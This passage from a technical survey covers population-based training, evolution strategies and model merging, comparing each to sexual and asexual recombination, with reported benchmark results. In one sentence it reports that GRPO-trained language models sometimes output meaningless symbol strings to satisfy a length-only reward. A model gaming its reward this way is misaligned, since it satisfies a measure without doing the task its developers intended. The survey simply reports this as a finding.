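Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate PBT with a problem that has two weights and a score of 1.2 − w₁² − w₂². Two networks start at (0.9, 0.9). The first network's settings let it train only w₁, and the second's let it train only w₂. If they never copy each other, each finishes with one weight still at 0.9 and a score of 0.39.

The table shows one round of copying between the two networks, with made-up amounts of progress. Network 2 copies network 1's weights but keeps its own settings.

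| | Network 1 | Score | Network 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.9, 0.9) | −0.42 | (0.9, 0.9) | −0.42 |
| After training | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.23 | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.14 |
| After copying | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.23 | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.23 |
| After more training | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.35 | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.79 |

The network that ends at (0.4, 0.5) inherited w₁ = 0.4 from its only parent, network 1. Network 2 had already lowered w₂ to 0.5, but copying erased that progress and training had to repeat it. Recombination could have made (0.4, 0.5) at once by taking one weight from each network. PBT therefore resembles an asexual population with periods of gradient learning between rounds of selection, and it has its own form of clonal interference.

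The interference is less harmful to PBT than to bacteria, because the slope for w₂ is still there after copying, so gradient descent recovers the lost improvement in one round of training. It does much more harm when the lost improvement came from luck, such as a favourable random start or a rare success while exploring a game.

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), which develops a mathematical theory of PBT, lists crossover and model merging as possible extensions.

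### Early winners

Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for their image and Atari experiments. In both, every network in the final population descended from a single original network. They explain that copying can only reduce the number of original lineages, because no new ones enter. Several lineages survived for a long time before one took over.

Chance alone would eventually leave all the networks with one shared ancestor. The image experiment had 45 networks and about 200 rounds of copying. If each round replaced nine networks and every ranking were random, this would take about 150 rounds, according to a standard approximation from population genetics. Consistent differences in performance make it happen much sooner.

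A lineage can also take over the population too early. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, trained 32 networks at a time to control simulated bodies. PBT beat separate training on three of five bodies after 50 million steps, but was behind on four after a billion. The table gives the best network's score after a billion steps, with their variant of PBT in the last column.

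| Simulated body | Separate training | PBT | Multiple-frequency PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

Doulazmi and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that lowering the learning rate often improves a network's score immediately but makes it less likely to find a better solution later, so frequent selection favours low learning rates. One humanoid population stopped improving after 340 million steps for this reason. The second is that the humanoid task has attractive local peaks, such as running on one leg, and a network has to do worse for a while to leave them.

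The other cause is the loss of diversity. To isolate it, the researchers gave every network the same fixed settings, so that copying could change only the weights. PBT still fell behind 32 separate networks on some tasks, but it did better on others because it spread the weights of lucky networks.

### Slower selection and separate groups

Selecting less often gives each network more time to recover from a temporary decline, but leaves poor networks running longer. Doulazmi and colleagues found that the best interval varied by task. It was 50 million steps for the humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah.

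Their variant uses several intervals at once. It divides the 32 networks into four groups of eight, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. A better network from another group can replace a middling one. The copy always includes the better network's weights, but includes its settings only if it comes from a slower group. This protects the slow groups from settings that help only in the short run. Performance was worse without this restriction, and also when the groups never exchanged networks.

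This design resembles Sewall Wright's divided populations, except that migrants replace residents instead of mating with them. A new solution therefore arrives intact. But without mating, networks on two different fitness peaks cannot produce offspring on a higher one, which organisms did in Cooper and Kerr's simulations.

An earlier remedy, FIRE PBT, favours settings that make networks improve quickly rather than those that currently score highest. Doulazmi and colleagues did not test against it, because it had no public implementation.

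A population method can also do well for reasons that have little to do with diversity. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tested a version of PBT that trained eight networks on a series of tasks, with the same total number of updates as a single network. This version had the best result among the reinforcement learning methods in eight of 18 settings, yet on six of 11 tasks its networks behaved less diversely than those of the two other population methods. The paper attributes the advantage to each network receiving fewer updates, which slowed the loss of the ability to learn new tasks.

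### PBT for language models

PBT contributed to programs that reached human level in a Quake III game and grandmaster level in StarCraft II, but few researchers have used it on language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) compared eight linked copies of a model with eight independent runs. All of them used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

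Test scores are noisy and frequent copying reduces diversity, so Xu and colleagues replace networks less readily. Only a network in the bottom quarter can change. If it is slightly behind the best, it keeps its weights and gets altered settings. If it is far behind, it copies the weights of one donor and takes each setting from either the donor or itself with equal chance, so only the settings have two parents.

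The linked runs had higher average scores on all four benchmarks, which covered reasoning and the use of software tools. On Enigmata, a set of logic puzzles, the percentages of correct answers late in training were:

| Starting settings | Independent runs, average | Independent runs, best | Linked runs, average | Linked runs, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | 75.4 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 78.1 |
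| Poor | 40.9 | 45.9 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

The linked runs were more uniform than the eight independent runs. But with well-tuned settings, a developer who picked the independent run with the highest validation score would have had a network almost as good as the best linked one.

With poor settings, all the independent runs improved at first and then got much worse. Copying networks without altering their settings raised the average to 70.1 per cent, because it replaced failing networks with ones that had not yet failed. Altering the settings provided the rest of the gain. On another benchmark, Xu and colleagues started eight new runs with typical settings from the final population. These did better than the original independent runs but worse than the linked ones, so better starting settings explained only part of the benefit.

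### Evolution strategies

PBT makes each new network from one parent. Evolution strategies (ES) make many randomly altered copies of one network and combine them all. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied to neural networks, each round has three steps:

1. Make n copies of the weights θ, and add σεᵢ to the i-th copy. Each εᵢ is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the changes.
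2. Run every copy and record its score Fᵢ.
3. Discard the copies and update the original weights:

θ ← θ + (α/nσ) Σ Fᵢεᵢ

The update moves the weights toward the random changes in copies that score well and away from those in copies with negative scores. Researchers usually rescale the scores so that below-average copies count as negative.

For example, suppose the score is 3w₁ + w₂, both weights start at 0, and σ is 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each random number be 1 or −1, and let the four copies cover every combination.

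| Random change ε | Score F | Contribution Fε |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) |
| (−1, 1) | −0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) |
| (−1, −1) | −0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) |

The contributions add up to (1.2, 0.4). Dividing by nσ = 0.4 gives (3, 1), which are exactly the slopes of the score. The second copy did fairly well despite a harmful change to w₂, but the other copies outweigh that change in the sum. Both weights therefore move in the right direction.

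The sum therefore mixes parts from every copy, much as recombination does when a population mixes freely. It is also an estimate of a gradient. Salimans and colleagues show that, on average, it equals the gradient of a smoothed score

J(θ) = average of F(θ + σε)

over all random changes ε. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, prove that this approaches the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks fast enough as the number of weights grows.

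The copies in a round differ only by random changes just made to the same weights, and all of them are discarded at the end of the round, so they have no time to develop separately. θ follows a single trajectory regardless of population size.

### Good combinations that cancel out

Smoothing can get ES past irregularities much narrower than σ, but it does not help with the three-weight problem, where the loss was (1 − abc)² + 0.1(a² + b² + c²) and gradient descent could not leave zero.

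Suppose ES starts at zero with σ = 0.9 and tries each of the eight combinations of plus and minus once. The copy (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) has a loss of 0.32, close to the minimum of 0.29. The copies (0.9, −0.9, −0.9), (−0.9, 0.9, −0.9) and (−0.9, −0.9, 0.9) have the same loss because their two minus signs cancel. The other four copies each have a loss of 3.23. The weights do not move, because the changes add up to zero within each group of four.

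A search that kept the best copy would have nearly solved the problem in one round. ES loses the solution by averaging that copy with others that are equally good but incompatible, much as free recombination breaks up a rare combination. Smoothing also raises the barrier slightly along the path where the three weights rise together, from 0.001 in the original loss to about 0.005 in the smoothed loss with σ = 0.5. In a small population, the copies' contributions would not cancel exactly, and the leftover noise might by chance carry the run over the barrier.

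### Thirty copies of a language model

Salimans and colleagues used up to 1,440 parallel processors, and researchers long assumed that larger networks would need far larger populations. But Qiu, Gan and colleagues (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 2025) trained every weight of language models with up to 8 billion weights using only 30 copies per round. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target number. Averaged over seven models, ES raised accuracy by 36 percentage points, while two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, raised it by 18 and 21 points respectively.

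Other comparisons are closer. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found ES within three or four points of GRPO and did not reproduce the large lead for ES on Countdown. The paper suggests that differences in implementation or settings may explain this. It also found that ES made small models forget more of their earlier abilities. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) says the researchers attributed this forgetting to larger changes spread over more of the weights.

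Sarkar and colleagues made large populations faster to run by giving the random changes a simple structure that processors can handle in bulk. Given the same hardware and time, their method brought a 1.5-billion-weight model to 35 per cent on Countdown, against 23 per cent for GRPO. They also trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies per round. It predicted text better than a small transformer trained by backpropagation (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58), but the two models had different designs, and the largest population took about 180 times as much computation.

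It is surprising that thirty random directions are enough for ES to improve a model, because they cover almost none of a space with billions of dimensions. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that the model kept improving even when all 30 copies were worse than it was. This rules out, for much of training, the explanation that ES works by moving toward a few copies that happen to be better than the original.

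This happens because random changes of a given size do roughly the same damage in every direction. Suppose it lowers each copy's score by 10 points, while the slope adds or subtracts up to 1. Every copy is worse than the original, but those that lose only 9 points lie in better directions than those that lose 11. Averaging also shortens the step. With the settings in these experiments, an update was about one eleventh as long as a single random change. If damage grows with the square of the distance, as in Dailey and colleagues' model, the update does about 1/120 as much damage.

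To test whether mixing mattered, the researchers updated the model using only the best of the 30 changes, scaled down to the size of a normal update. The model improved, but clearly less than with the full sum. Smaller random changes produced more copies that beat the original, but training was slower because small irregularities in the score hid the slope.

Most of each update is still noise. For a model with 7 billion weights and 30 copies, Dailey and colleagues calculate that the weights move about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. An ES run can therefore end up far from where a gradient run would, even if both follow the same slope.

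In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved models with an even smaller population, two copies per round, on tasks that score each answer as right or wrong, once they stopped rescaling the scores. Two copies are enough to measure a slope, but hardly enough to store useful variants for later.

ES may nevertheless favour different solutions from reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving answers of the right length. GRPO sometimes learned to output short strings of meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept the model close to the original, but ES did not do this in any reported run. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that ES favours weights whose neighbours also score well, and weights that produce a narrow trick rarely have such neighbours. They used one task, with four runs per setting, and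 have not tested the explanation directly.

### Evolving programs instead of weights

Some systems use a language model to evolve computer programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and, in each generation, asks a language model to modify some of the better ones (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes how a prompt containing several programs lets the model combine their ideas, which is a form of crossover. AlphaEvolve can also divide its programs into separate "islands" to preserve diversity (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

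These systems can have both a lasting population and recombination, but the search does not change the language model's weights. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve operates entirely after training. Recombination here can produce a better program without changing the model's learned goals or abilities.

### Pooling, separation and joint assembly

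Evolution strategies (ES) provide pooling and separation, but only for small changes to one network within one round. An ordinary gradient does both more precisely, so ES is mainly useful when a gradient is hard to compute or unavailable. ES does not provide joint assembly, because its averaging can cancel out combinations that work.

PBT provides none of the three between lineages. In the four-weight problem, it could copy one network over the other, but it could never combine their two useful pairs of weights. Pooling and separation happen only within each lineage, through gradient steps, which can also repair flaws a network inherited from its parent.

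PBT's population gives it one advantage over a single run, and this advantage doesn't require recombination. While one network gets worse, perhaps on its way to something better, the others keep the best solution found so far. If that network reaches a higher peak before the next round of selection, its weights can spread. This works only if selection is slow enough that a network isn't replaced while it is temporarily behind. Large asexual populations tunnel through fitness valleys in a similar way.

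## Model merging: when the weights of separate networks can be combined

PBT copies one parent whole, so it can't combine useful weights from two networks. Crossover or averaging might, and researchers have tried both. The main obstacle is that two networks can compute the same function with their parts in different places.

Most people who merge models avoid this obstacle by using networks with a recent common ancestor. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, notes that the repository Hugging Face had passed three million models by 2026. Most public models are variants of a few base models, and thousands are merges.

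### The same function in a different order

A small network can compute the absolute value of a number x with two hidden units. Unit A outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Unit B outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, so their order doesn't matter. In the table, the incoming weight is 1 for unit A and −1 for unit B.

| Network | Incoming weights | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
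|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1, units (A, B) | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Parent 2, units (B, A) | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| First unit from parent 1, second from parent 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the parents | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Both parents work perfectly, but neither offspring works. Crossover produced (A, A), which duplicates one unit and lacks the other, and averaging cancelled both units.

Researchers in neuroevolution, which uses evolutionary algorithms to build neural networks, call this the competing conventions problem. It gets worse in larger networks. Suppose two parents have the same 512 features in unrelated orders, and an offspring takes the unit at each position from either parent with equal chance. Each feature is at one position in the first parent and usually at another in the second. The offspring loses a feature if, at both positions, it takes the unit from the parent that has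 a different feature there. This happens a quarter of the time, so about 128 features disappear and about as many appear twice.

A layer of n units has n! possible orders. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements for a network with three layers of 512 units. Gradient descent uses only the slope at its current weights, so these equivalents don't matter to a single training run, but they do matter to any search that combines distant networks.

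### Lining up the parts before crossing them

Organisms solve a similar problem by lining up matching stretches of DNA before exchanging them. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (Uriot and Izzo, 2020) reviews several substitutes that early neuroevolution researchers tried. Some gave up crossover and relied on mutation. Thierens sorted the units in each layer by their bias, a constant that a unit adds to its input, so that equivalent networks would have the same order, but this ignores what the units do. Montana and Davis matched units by comparing their responses to the same inputs.

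*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), by Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen, describes NEAT, an algorithm that uses ancestry to match connections between networks. NEAT starts with networks that have no hidden units and adds units and connections by mutation. Each new connection gets a number, which the network's descendants inherit. When two networks mate, NEAT lines up connections with the same number and takes each from either parent at random. If only one parent has a connection, the offspring inherits it only if that parent is the fitter one.

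Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a simulated cart that has to balance two poles. Every run succeeded with or without crossover, but crossover reduced the average number of network evaluations by about a third, from 5,557 to 3,600. Gradual growth mattered more, as 80 per cent of runs failed when every network had a fixed set of ten hidden units instead.

Uriot and Izzo returned to matching units by behaviour, using networks that gradient descent had already trained. They ran the same images through both parents, paired the units whose outputs were most closely correlated, reordered one parent's units to match the other's, and then averaged the weights. The offspring kept what the parents had learned, and some had a lower loss on held-out images than either parent. Matching can't be perfect, because some units in one network have no counterpart in the other and many respond mostly to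 noise.

### Loss barriers and shared beginnings

To measure whether two networks are compatible, researchers follow the straight line between their weights. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along this line, compared with what the losses at its two ends would predict:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, L is the loss and α runs from 0 to 1. *BUMP* (2026) subtracts the plain average of the two losses instead, which makes little difference when the networks perform about equally well. In the absolute-value example, with squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, both parents have a loss of 0 and their midpoint has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. Swapping the units of the second parent makes the two networks identical and removes the barrier.

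Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. Earlier researchers had found that curved paths of nearly constant loss usually connect trained networks, but a curved path doesn't help with averaging, because the average of two networks lies on the straight line between them.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how much shared history two networks need. They made two copies of an image classifier at some point in its training, then finished training each on the same images in a different random order. When they made the copies at the very start, a severe barrier separated most pairs, and networks partway along the line between the two sets of weights did no better than random guessing. Copies made a little later ended up connected, which the researchers defined as error rising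 by less than 2 percentage points along that line.

| Network | Images | Training needed before copying |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies split off later in training also have less time to drift apart, which might have explained the result. But when every pair of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies was given a full training run after the split, the barriers were the same. Early training therefore determines which connected region a run will end in, and most of the run takes place inside that region. Lottery tickets fit the same pattern, because the pruned networks reached full accuracy only when their copies ended up connected.

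### Removing barriers between unrelated networks

In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks trained by SGD on the same task would be linearly connected if their units were in the right order. Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to find such an order. The first matches units by their outputs, as Uriot and Izzo did. The second matches them by their weights and needs no data. It goes through the layers repeatedly, choosing the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, and usually finishes within seconds or minutes. The third learns the order by a form of training, which gives the best results but takes far more computation.

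With these methods, the researchers removed the barrier between two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. On ImageNet, reordering lowered the barrier but did not eliminate it, and they suggested that wider networks might do better. Barriers between reordered networks were high early in training and shrank as training went on.

The result depends on how SGD trains networks. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two solutions to a task that no reordering could connect, so the loss landscape contains incompatible solutions that SGD seems to avoid. Changes other than reordering can also leave a network's function intact. Guijt and colleagues point out that one can reverse the signs of the incoming and outgoing weights of units that use tanh, a common activation function, much like the paired minus signs in the three-weight example.

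Merging many unrelated networks is harder than merging two. Ainsworth and colleagues proposed aligning each network with the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that an average of unaligned networks is a bad target because it may be a poor network. Its method merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, instead aligns all the networks with a shared arrangement that isn't taken from any one of them.

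*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still lists shared early training and alignment as the two usual conditions for linear connectivity. Alignment is useful in research, but the language models that people merge in practice nearly always share their early training.

### Averages and task vectors

The simplest merge of N networks is the average of their weights:

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N

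When all the networks come from the same base model, we can instead combine what each one learned after leaving it. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base:

τ = θ − θ_base

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses task vectors to make an offspring from two language models:

θ_child = θ_base + [ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂)]τ₁ + [ω₂/(ω₁ + ω₂)]τ₂

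One merging method draws the mixing coefficients ω₁ and ω₂ at random for each offspring. If they are equal, the offspring is the plain average of its parents. Other methods add the task vectors without making the coefficients sum to 1.

Suppose a weight is 2.0 in the base model, 2.6 in a mathematics specialist and still 2.0 in a coding specialist. Averaging the two specialists gives 2.3, which halves the change that helped with mathematics. Adding both task vectors to the base model in full gives 2.6, which keeps the whole change. But if the coding specialist had lowered the weight to 1.5, adding both would give 2.1, because the two changes would mostly cancel. A method called TIES therefore drops changes on which the specialists conflict.

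If each specialist takes one gradient step from the base model, its task vector is −α times the gradient of its own loss, where α is the learning rate. Adding two such vectors gives −α times the gradient of the summed loss, which is exactly the step a single model would take if it trained on both tasks. Crisostomi proves that this remains approximately true after longer training, under certain assumptions. To the extent that it holds, merging pools improvements as an ordinary batch mixing both tasks does, and provides nothing that a single run lacks. Its practical advantage is that the specialists can train separately, without sharing their data.

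### Searching for a good merge

Developers at first chose merging coefficients by hand. In 2024 Takuya Akiba and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to choose them. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, write the general problem as

θ* = argmax Σⱼ s(xⱼ | θ), where θ = h_w(θ₁, …, θ_K)

The function h merges K parent models according to a list of coefficients w, such as one per layer for each parent. The score s measures how well the merged model does on example xⱼ, and the search looks for the coefficients with the highest total score across the examples. In this approach, the population consists of lists of coefficients. The parent models stay fixed, and a successful merge does not become a parent.

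Abrantes and colleagues, at the company Sakana AI, changed this in their own method, M2N2. It keeps an archive of perhaps 20 networks and repeats four steps:

1. Choose one parent that does well on examples few others can solve.
2. Choose a second parent that is strong where the first is weak.
3. Merge them at a random split point with a random mixing ratio.
4. Add the offspring to the archive if it beats the worst member, which it replaces.

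The split point divides the list of weights in two. With a mixing ratio t, the offspring is

(f_t(A₁, B₁), f_(1−t)(A₂, B₂))

where A₁ and B₁ are the parents' weights before the split and A₂ and B₂ those after it. The function f moves a fraction t of the way from A to B, along an arc instead of a straight line. At t = 0.2, the offspring is mostly A before the split and mostly B after it. At t = 0, it takes the first part entirely from A and the second entirely from B, which is ordinary crossover at one point. At t = 0.5, it is an even blend throughout. Because offspring become parents, repeated merging can build up patterns with many boundaries, whereas earlier methods fixed the boundaries in advance.

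### Competition and choice of mates in M2N2

M2N2 preserves diversity by making networks share the credit for each example. A network's fitness is

Σⱼ cⱼ s(xⱼ | θ) / (zⱼ + ε)

where zⱼ is the archive's total score on example j, cⱼ is the credit available for it, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If 19 networks classify an image correctly, each gets about 1/19 of a point for it. A network that alone classifies some other image correctly gets a whole point. A specialist can therefore stay in the archive even if its overall accuracy is low.

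The attraction of network A to network B is

Σⱼ [cⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)] × max(s(xⱼ | B) − s(xⱼ | A), 0)

Only examples on which B does better than A count, and those that few networks solve count most. If A fails on an image that ten networks can classify, B gains 0.1 for getting it right, or 0.5 if only two networks can classify it.

Abrantes and colleagues first evolved small networks of 19,210 weights each from random starts to recognize handwritten digits, using random noise as mutation. A standard genetic algorithm with crossover did better at first than one without it, but settled on a worse solution because crossover used up the population's diversity. M2N2 reached a much higher accuracy than either. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that worked on the weights directly, did about as well as M2N2 but took 15 hours for ten runs instead of one hour.

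Weakening the competition or using a smaller archive made M2N2 improve faster at first but finish with worse results. The split point and the choice of mates hardly mattered when the networks started from random weights, but they mattered more when the parents were two networks already trained, one on the digits 0 to 4 and the other on 5 to 9.

Next, the researchers merged two language models with 7 billion weights each, one specialized in mathematics and one in using websites. The scores below are percentages on a set of school mathematics problems and a simulated shopping task.

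| Model or method | Mathematics | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Website specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| CMA-ES, one coefficient per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| M2N2 without choice of mates | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

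The benefit from choosing mates is smaller than the variation between runs, and each method had only three runs. The benefit from split points is clearer. Every merge had a higher average than either parent, but M2N2's offspring lost 34 points in mathematics. Keeping both specialists and sending each question to the right one would have averaged 81.6.

Merging image generators produced a model whose images for Japanese captions matched the original images slightly better than those of its best parent, which had been trained on Japanese. It could still handle English prompts, although the search for how to combine the weights had used only Japanese captions.

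M2N2 used no mutation on any of these larger models because random changes rarely help them. It could therefore only rearrange and blend what gradient descent had already put into the parents. Merging can also train a network from scratch, but so far it has done so only with a network small enough that gradient descent would train it easily.

### Evolutionary merging in 2026

Evaluating candidates is the most compute-intensive part of evolutionary merging. Crisostomi reduced this compute by a factor of up to 50 by testing each model on a small set of questions and estimating from the results how it would do on the rest. *EvoGM* (2026) trains a second model to propose promising merging coefficients, and uses the best merges as parents in the next round.

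The improvements in general-purpose language models have been small. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging*, merged two 3-billion-weight models layer by layer:

θ⁽ˡ⁾ = λ⁽ˡ⁾θ_A⁽ˡ⁾ + (1 − λ⁽ˡ⁾)θ_B⁽ˡ⁾

Each layer's coefficient depends on each parent's score and on how many of that parent's weights in the layer the method has set to zero. Where one parent has a zero, the other parent's weight can take its place. The best version scored 79.8 per cent in mathematics, compared with 74.2 for a plain average, but its score on a multilingual test fell from 18.5 to 17.0. The researchers left out one coding model because further training had changed it so much from its base model that it was less compatible.

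The Korean company VIDRAFT has used evolutionary merging to make a family of models with 4 to 35 billion weights, including second-generation merges. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, describe a search over 14 numbers that control how much of each parent's task vector goes into each part of the offspring. The search combines these numbers with a measure of how strongly each part responds to reasoning problems. The 27-billion-weight model scored as follows:

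| Test | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Plain merge | Evolved merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 85.5 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
| Science reasoning (ARC-Challenge) | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 77.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 75.4 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
| Average of nine tests | 76.7 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 78.6 |

On GPQA Diamond, the offspring beat its better parent by the equivalent of one or two of the test's 198 questions. The search also depended on the measure of how the parts respond, and without it the offspring scored 84.4, below both parents. But the offspring outscored its better parent on eight of the nine tests, with no further training by gradient descent.

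### Networks that follow different rules

Networks with the same ancestor can still be incompatible. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of a small output layer.

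The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences but formed two clusters. The straight line between two models in the same cluster had no significant barrier, while lines between the clusters did. Models in the smaller cluster mostly checked whether the two sentences shared words, so they would accept that "The dog was scared by the cat" follows from "The dog scared the cat". Models in the larger cluster took grammar into account. Models that had learned to recognize paraphrases formed similar clusters.

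As training continued, a run near the center of the word-matching cluster became more firmly attached to it, but a run near the edge sometimes drifted into the other cluster. A single run can therefore get stuck with whichever of two rules it learned early, even when both fit the training data. Averaging two models from different clusters doesn't solve this, because the average lies on the barrier between the clusters. In Crona's landscape, by contrast, parents on two peaks could have offspring on a higher one.

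The clusters did not perform identically on ordinary test sentences, so the difference in rules may not be the only one that matters. Models in sharper minima were not consistently worse at generalizing, which counts against sharpness as a simpler explanation. Points between two word-matching models sometimes had a lower loss on the difficult sentences than either model, so the region contained solutions that did better on them than the ones SGD had found there.

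Gilestro investigated whether such incompatibility comes from the distance between two networks' weights or from disagreement in what they have learned. In small image classifiers that had learned the same task from different random starts, reordering and rescaling the units reduced the barrier from 0.04 to 0.001. When the two networks had learned conflicting labels for the same images, the same alignment barely changed the barrier (0.502 before and 0.497 after), and the averaged network was useless. As the share of conflicting labels rose, the merged network's relative performance fell from 97 to 3 per cent.

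Distance between the networks did no harm when what they had learned did not conflict. In another test, each network learned classes of images that the other had forgotten. Each classified about half of all the images correctly, but a network made by averaging their weights classified 95.5 per cent correctly, even when the two had trained apart for 6.4 times as long as their shared ancestor had trained.

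Language models behaved similarly. Gilestro taught pairs of models opposite conventions for ambiguous requests, such as whether "sort this list" means ascending or descending order. In three repetitions, the merged models scored 2, 12 and 16 per cent on these requests, while their parents scored 23 to 25 per cent. Models trained on unrelated skills merged better after 12 passes through the data than after one. Across 39 pairs, merging reduced accuracy more when the parents gave different answers to the same questions (correlation 0.45). The distance between the parents' weights did not predict this loss.

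This seems to conflict with reports, including the one on the excluded coding model, that long separate training makes models hard to merge. Long training may often produce conflicting behaviors as well as distance. The controlled experiments used small classifiers and small sets of added weights, so distance alone could still matter for much larger changes.

### How merging differs from sex

Sexual recombination and model merging both work best between relatives, because members of a species share a layout of genes and fine-tuned copies of a base model share an arrangement of units. Abrantes and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that selection would keep a population of merging models compatible, because a network that could no longer produce good offspring would stop improving and die out.

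Sexual reproduction passes on each allele whole, whereas merging by averaging blends the parents' weights. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued that if offspring were averages of their parents, repeated mating would dilute any rare improvement before selection could spread it. Gilestro applies this objection to merging. Averaging halves a change that only one of two parents has, so after five rounds with partners that lack it, about 3 per cent would remain.

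How much the dilution matters depends on the task. Gilestro added a small set of weights, called an adapter, to each of three copies of a language model and trained each adapter on one kind of puzzle. On easy tasks, merged 7-billion-weight models scored 87 per cent overall, compared with 81 per cent for the best specialist, and did reasonably well on every kind of puzzle. This is pooling, since each parent contributed a skill that was useful alone. On harder tasks, the averaged model scored 41 per cent, the same as the best specialist, while sending each question to the right specialist gave a score of 50 per cent.

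Sexual recombination also repeats over many generations, whereas developers often merge models only once. Gilestro followed three lineages of a 1.5-billion-weight model for six generations. In each generation, every lineage learned one of six skills, then merged or stayed separate according to a fixed rule. The lineages learned the skills in different orders. The table gives the final accuracy over all six skills.

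| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 79.6% |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 79.2% |
| Merge for two generations, then stop | 79.3% |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 66% |
| Always merge with another lineage | 27% |

Merging helped at first, when each lineage lacked skills the others had, and the lineages that could decline a merge led by 68 to 60 per cent. The lead disappeared because every lineage eventually learned every skill. A single model that learned all six skills in turn also reached 80 per cent. Recombination made learning faster but did not improve the final result, as the Fisher–Muller argument would predict for skills that are useful separately.

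The collapse under constant merging is harder to explain. Two of the skills required different answer formats, "yes" or "no" for one and "1" or "2" for the other. Gilestro changed when the lineages learned these two skills, but the timing of the collapse did not shift with them. The collapse might have come from the age of the adapters or the number of skills they held, which increased together. Sexual populations can mix every generation without this kind of breakdown, partly because they exchange intact alleles and selection removes poor offspring.

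### Whether merging can assemble parts that are useless alone

The language-model experiments above test only pooling. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which merged models solved new problems by chaining their parents' skills. This is closer to joint assembly, but the parents had learned each of those skills for its own sake.

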